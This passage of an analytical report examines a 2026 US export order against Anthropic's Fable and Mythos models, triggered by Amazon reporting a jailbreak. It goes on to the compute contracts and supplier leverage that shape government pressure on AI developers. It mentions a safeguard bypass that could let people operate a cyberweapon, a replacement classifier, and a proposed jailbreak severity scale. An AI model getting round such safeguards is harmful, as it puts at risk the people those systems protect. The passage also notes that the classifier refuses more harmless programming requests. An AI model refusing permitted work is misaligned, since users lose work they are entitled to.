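Unnamed officials said that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic's unnamed source said that the ultimatum came at 1 p.m. and that the company had received no earlier warning of a security threat. The two sides may have been describing different calls. They agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models before the letter came, and that Amodei considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify withdrawing them. Fortune reported that unnamed officials had told Politico that Bessent told Amodei on one call he was making a bad decision.

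The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic tested several models less capable than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, took a similar view of the finding, according to GeekWire. Sacks replied that any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious. The government has not published its own analysis.

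Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called. Asked who made such assessments, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the later ones and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since officials could admire the safeguards and still think the model too dangerous if anyone got past them. But together they make it harder to explain why the matter could not wait a few days.

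Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had earlier given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, then added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecoms company when the government asked.

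Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks and that the company keeps those discussions private. That fits a claim by one of Politico's unnamed sources that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. It fits less easily with the story that Jassy happened to mention the finding on a call about something else, though both accounts could be true if different people at Amazon were talking to different officials.

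Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Together, the accounts suggest that some agencies already wanted controls on Mythos and that Amazon's report gave them a specific reason to act that week.

### The lifting of the order and Anthropic's undertakings

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown took part in the later negotiations and met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

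On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations without a licence. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. Fable 5 remained unavailable until he withdrew the whole order on June 30. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working again on Bedrock on July 1.

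Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also refuses more harmless programming requests. Lutnick said that in exchange for the lifting, Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help to develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own list was longer:

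- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them see its threat reports before publication.
- It will assign staff and a significant amount of compute to joint security research.
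- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and an executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release. But the June 12 letter showed what might happen to companies that didn't take part. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June 2 order. Axios quoted a person familiar with the episode who called the result "a de-facto licensing regime."

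OpenAI's next release suggests that the warning had an effect. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown recorded that the company restricted the launch at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. No export order against OpenAI is publicly known. OpenAI had previewed the model to officials, and its customers did not lose a product they were already using.

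### Why would Amazon report its own partner?

Amazon had at least five interests in Anthropic. It had invested billions of dollars in the company, rented it servers and chips, and resold its models. It also sold its own competing models, and it provided cloud services to the US government.

Most of Amazon's financial interests were against a shutdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public weeks earlier, so an order that made the company look risky could reduce the value of Amazon's stake. Amazon also lost the chance to sell Fable on Bedrock. Its income from renting compute to Anthropic was less at risk, because Anthropic still had to pay its compute commitments. As a competitor, Amazon might have gained some customers, but customers who lost Fable could also switch to an older Claude model, OpenAI or Google. Any gain was probably small compared with the possible damage to its investment.

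Amazon had good reasons to report the hole it had found in a powerful hacking model, even if it did not want the government to ban anything. It is a government contractor, and officials might have trusted it less with their own systems if they had later learned that it said nothing. It also runs servers for a very large number of businesses that attackers might target.

Amazon's reported actions are consistent with a responsible warning. It told Anthropic first, and Jassy presented the problem as one that also affected other developers. The accounts include no request from him to remove Fable. Researchers who proposed that cloud providers help regulate AI had wanted them to report roughly this kind of danger, and other companies evidently thought the matter was worth a call.

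Still, Anthropic had very little time to respond. Security researchers commonly give a company weeks or months to repair a flaw before they publish it, but Jassy was talking to the Treasury Secretary within two days of the model's release. The usual delay may not be appropriate for a private warning to officials, which doesn't help attackers the way publication might. But Jassy must have known that the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms, as Herrera and Nolan pointed out, and could have foreseen that officials might react strongly. It is not known whether he did. Some of his employees joked that Amazon had "snitched".

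Amazon's advantage was its access to officials. Any customer with enough skill could have found the problem by testing Fable, without running the servers. But an independent researcher with the same finding could hardly have described it to the Treasury Secretary that afternoon, and officials might not have acted on it by the following evening. A hyperscaler's warning carries weight because the government already relies on the company for technical advice and computing.

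On this evidence, Amazon was probably right to report the finding, and the government's response is easier to criticize. The government gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, according to the company, and then issued an order without giving reasons. But a supplier with worse motives could also exaggerate a weakness in a customer's model, omit that its own model had the same weakness, and never have to defend the claim to the customer. Unless an attack is already under way, officials could reduce this risk by asking for such reports in writing, showing them to the developer, and running the same test on rival models before acting.

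Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would make it harder to exaggerate how serious a jailbreak is. It would also give Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, a formal part in deciding when its products are dangerous.

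Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks itself may do more to limit its suppliers' influence, because a supplier's call will alarm officials less if the developer has already told them about the weakness. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Fortune that the episode might lead developers to tell the government less about their models. They might also share less with their cloud providers for the same reason, though a developer that wants a provider to resell its model cannot stop the provider from testing it.

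The First Amendment cases on jawboning forbid only coercion, so they would give Anthropic little help against a supplier that talks to officials voluntarily. If officials did ask Amazon for its opinion of Fable, Anthropic would have to show that they threatened Amazon to get it and that they were trying to punish Anthropic's speech.

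## Who owns the computing power and who bargains with the state

Five companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI own very little. Both rent compute under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly from companies that also compete with them or own part of them. Such suppliers have reasons both to protect a developer from the government and to abandon the developer.

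### Owners and users of AI chips

The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their share was 63 percent in early 2024 and had risen by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, called TPUs (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*). The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

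The companies that own the most chips do not always train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own chips |
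| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX's own chips |

These are middle estimates with wide margins. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google uses about half of its machine-learning compute for its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendations.

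Google owns DeepMind and supplies its computing power, so a government cannot press DeepMind through a separate cloud provider. It would have to press Google itself, which it could do through any of Google's businesses, from advertising to government cloud contracts. The same applies to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

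OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If one supplier cut off either company, other suppliers would have enough chips to replace the lost compute, but other customers would be using most of them. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world's supply and use about 80 percent within five years. They would then have few other sources of compute after a cutoff, but the chips' owners would also struggle to find other customers of that size.

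### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic published the terms of its main supply agreements when it filed to go public on October 26, 2026. It promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). A week later it amended the filing and raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

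| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does so |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft does so; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
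| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

SpaceXAI can also end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. It could therefore stop supplying Anthropic in the spring of 2027 without breaking the contract or giving a political reason.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely because they cover different things. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted recent deals. From the October filing, Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The larger figure matches the sum of three items:

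$475 billion (cloud) + $150 billion (later TPU capacity) + $125 billion (leases) = $750 billion

The amended filing puts commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The increase in Google's minimum explains only $6.8 billion of the difference, so the rest must come from other deals or a broader count. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or falls under agreements that someone has a right to end, which leaves $681.6 billion. Anthropic expected to pay only $69.8 billion of the total in the year to September 2027.

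The conditions include whether a supplier can obtain financing, facilities or "regulatory approvals". An official who held up a permit for a data centre could therefore delay Anthropic's compute without mentioning Anthropic. Anthropic also warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own need for compute first and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it, Forlini reported.

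### Suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Amazon and Google own about 28 percent of Anthropic between them. Their holdings were worth more than $300 billion at the November share offering's price of $83 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, the memory-chip maker Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

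The suppliers' shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Amazon therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic accept a government demand, however much of the company it owns.

Amazon and Google also have influence through their financing agreements. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met revenue targets and other conditions, and Google's November share purchase cut that to $10 billion, as Zinner (2026) noted in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. If a government measure reduced Anthropic's revenue or delayed its servers for long enough, the company could also lose this financing.

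Losing a large cloud provider would hurt Anthropic less than most companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. With that much money, it could outbid other customers for spare chips, but it could not quickly build a replacement for a large cloud.

Anthropic also relies on cloud providers to reach customers. It pays them fees on nearly half of its sales, as Rijo (2026) found in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

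### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has become less dependent on a single supplier. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs and about 81 percent of the direct cost of providing its products. These figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and Cape Fear Advisors summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and another with Amazon in February 2026, two months before Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products.

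Microsoft remains one of OpenAI's largest suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It also lists $248 billion at Amazon for OpenAI and Anthropic together, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion. Oracle therefore has about 41 percent of OpenAI's contracts by value, Microsoft 34 percent and Amazon 19 percent.

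OpenAI has not published most of its cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell which of these suppliers could leave quickly.

### Data centres of their own

Both companies reportedly want to own some of their compute (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*). Anthropic's programme, Anthropic Direct, gives it more control but mostly replaces one kind of supplier with others. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest.

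Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. Rijo found that the interest rate on new notes is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent during a "Breach Period". Google has agreed to support some of the data-centre loans if Fluidstack, a company that rents the sites, stops paying, according to Epoch AI.

A government that wanted to stop such a data centre could press the landlord, the lender, the power company or Broadcom. None of them could shut off Claude as simply as a cloud provider can disable an account, though a landlord or power company could cut the electricity. Anthropic would gain some protection against a sudden cutoff, but it would depend on more companies to finish each site. It would also still depend partly on a large cloud provider, because Google supports the loans.

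### A model of when a supplier gives in

A simple model can show what a supplier has to weigh. Let *V* be what it would lose by cutting off the developer, *L* what it would lose if the government punished it for refusing, and *p* the chance that the government would do so. A supplier that cares only about money complies when:

*p* × *L* > *V*

Suppose a government tells a cloud provider to drop an AI developer, and the provider has $20 billion at risk in government contracts and permits. Dropping the developer would cost the provider $4 billion in profit, even after it rented the machines to someone else. It should comply if it thinks the chance of punishment for refusing is above 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percent.

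If the provider also owns shares in the developer, and a cutoff would reduce their value by $10 billion, *V* rises to $14 billion. The provider should then refuse to cut the developer off unless the chance of punishment is above 70 percent.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could matter more to it than the payments it receives from Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. A 10 percent fall from the $83 offer price would reduce the value of those notes by about $15 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average only about $11 billion a year, and much of that covers Amazon's costs.

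Officials can also offer the supplier something. If *B* is the value of the favour, the supplier complies when:

*p* × *L* + *B* > *V*

If the government offered a permit worth $6 billion to a cloud provider that owns shares in the developer, the provider's threshold would fall from 70 to 40 percent. The offer could be unlawful under *NRA v. Vullo*, but the developer might never hear of it.

The law affects *p* because a supplier can expect a penalty for disobeying a clear statute but may expect a court to protect it from a legally doubtful order.

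*V* also depends on what the other suppliers do. If a larger supplier has already left and the developer is failing, the remaining ones cannot save much of their investment by refusing to leave. In the example, the provider would lose its $10 billion either way, and its threshold would fall back to 20 percent. Each supplier therefore has reason to watch the others, and the first large one to leave could lead others to follow quickly.

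### How many suppliers are enough?

Suppose a developer needs 60 percent of its current computing capacity to keep its main services running, and cannot replace lost capacity in time. If three suppliers provide 50, 30 and 20 percent, losing the largest leaves only half, and those services stop. If five suppliers provide 20 percent each, the developer can lose any two and keep the services running, but not three.

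The benefit of having more suppliers depends on whether they decide separately. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of complying with a government demand. The developer's chance of failure is then:

| Suppliers' shares | Each decides separately | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 36% | 30% |
| Five with 20 percent each | 16% | 30% |

If the developer spreads its compute over five suppliers that decide separately, its risk falls by more than half. The risk doesn't fall if the suppliers all face the same threat, get similar legal advice and reach the same decision.

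Anthropic's and OpenAI's main suppliers are likely to face the same threat. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and SpaceX launches military satellites. Hegseth's February 2026 order covered all of Anthropic's suppliers with military business at once.

A developer that buys equal amounts of computing power from five suppliers could survive losing all the federal contractors among them only if at least three had no federal business. Few suppliers without federal business are large enough. Anthropic has a contract with Nscale, a British cloud company, but the contract's average yearly value is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nscale presumably has yet to build most of the capacity the contract covers. It also needs chips, and the US government can press the companies that sell them.

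Anthropic has many suppliers, but much of its spending will go to one of them. Once SpaceXAI has delivered everything it promised, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Spread evenly over the contract terms, Anthropic's minimum payments to other suppliers come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6 billion for Microsoft. SpaceXAI will therefore receive a little over half of the total for these four.

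Its share of the computing power is probably smaller, because Anthropic pays much more for short-term capacity and may buy more than the minimum from the others. Anthropic also has suppliers outside these four. Still, the company that receives the most money under these agreements will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice, sells a rival model and does a lot of business with the government.

OpenAI's contracts follow a similar pattern. If capacity were proportional to contract value, losing Oracle would leave OpenAI with 59 percent of its capacity, just below the level at which the imaginary developer fails. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different years and much of the capacity does not exist yet.

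Developers can improve their position by keeping spare capacity and making their AI models easy to move. Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In the model, a developer that could delay its research and manage on 40 percent of its capacity would survive the loss of any one of the three unequal suppliers, or any three of the five equal ones. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research, so it could probably manage on reduced capacity for a while by delaying that research.

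### Does concentration help the state or the developer?

One view is that concentrated ownership makes the state's job easier because officials need to persuade only a few companies. The app-store removals and the sanctions on Russian cloud customers support this. A developer cut off by the five largest owners of AI compute would have to compete for the remaining 29 percent.

Officials still need those few companies to agree. None of the large cloud providers is known to have dropped Anthropic in March 2026, though all had received the same instruction. Concentrated ownership makes demands easier to issue much more reliably than it makes the owners more likely to obey.

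The opposite view is that owners this large can refuse government demands. Anthropic's average yearly commitment equals about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue, 2.1 percent of Microsoft's and 4.1 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Companies that large can survive a dispute with one government department, while smaller contractors were quicker to look for alternatives to Claude.

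The evidence for this view is still weak, because the hyperscalers also had large investments in Anthropic and a good legal argument. Microsoft's size did not exempt it from complying with US sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Size seems to help a supplier resist an order whose legality is doubtful, but there is little sign that it helps against a clearly lawful one.

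The same revenue figures could also mean that large owners have little reason to fight for Anthropic. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, has a contract with Anthropic whose average yearly value is about 39 percent of Akamai's revenue. For SpaceX the figure is 63 percent. These suppliers would lose a far larger share of their revenue if Anthropic left, so they have a stronger motive to protect Anthropic but perhaps less ability to do so. SpaceX has plenty of influence in Washington, but it also needs federal licences for its rockets and satellites.

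Equity stakes give the hyperscalers the motive that revenue alone does not. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic promised to spend with it over ten years. Seven suppliers bought shares in November, less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply chain designation. Evidently they either did not expect the government to make them abandon Anthropic soon or thought the investment was worth the risk.

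Even companies with no such stake may defend a developer. *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's competitors filed briefs supporting its lawsuit. They might have gained customers from the ban, but they could also have been the next targets. The suppliers' investments may therefore not fully explain their support in March.

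Amazon's warning to the government in June is the main evidence against relying on shareholders. Even if Amazon acted responsibly, a developer cannot assume that suppliers with a stake in it will keep its problems private.

The contracts may help explain why a supplier would protect a developer's servers more firmly than the developer's products. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's servers without a valid legal reason, Anthropic could accuse Amazon of a serious breach and try to end its commitment. If the government banned one of Anthropic's models instead, Anthropic would still owe Amazon its minimum payments. Amazon's shares might fall in both cases, but only the first would directly endanger the contract.

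Owners of computing power may also trade a developer's interests for their own. The federal government has brought antitrust suits against Amazon and Google, and all the large cloud providers need permits and power for new data centres. An official could offer a provider help with one of these problems in return for a favour concerning a developer, without the developer taking part in the negotiation.

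There is no public evidence that a supplier has made this trade. Nvidia and AMD did agree to give the government a share of their Chinese revenue when they needed export licences, which shows that suppliers will make unusual concessions to protect their own sales. But sharing revenue is different from giving up a customer, and neither company is known to have offered to restrict an American developer.

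A trade would also be hard to detect, because the supplier would not have to cut anyone off. It could deliver a new cluster three months late, give its own models the first chips, or decline to renew a contract, any of which could have an ordinary business explanation. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that such trades don't happen.

A developer can negotiate some protection before it signs a contract. It could ask for a long notice period, written disclosure of any government request about its account, and a promise to challenge doubtful orders in court, like the one Microsoft offered British public bodies. Anthropic is a valuable enough customer to ask for such terms, but it has already committed to Google and Microsoft until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036.
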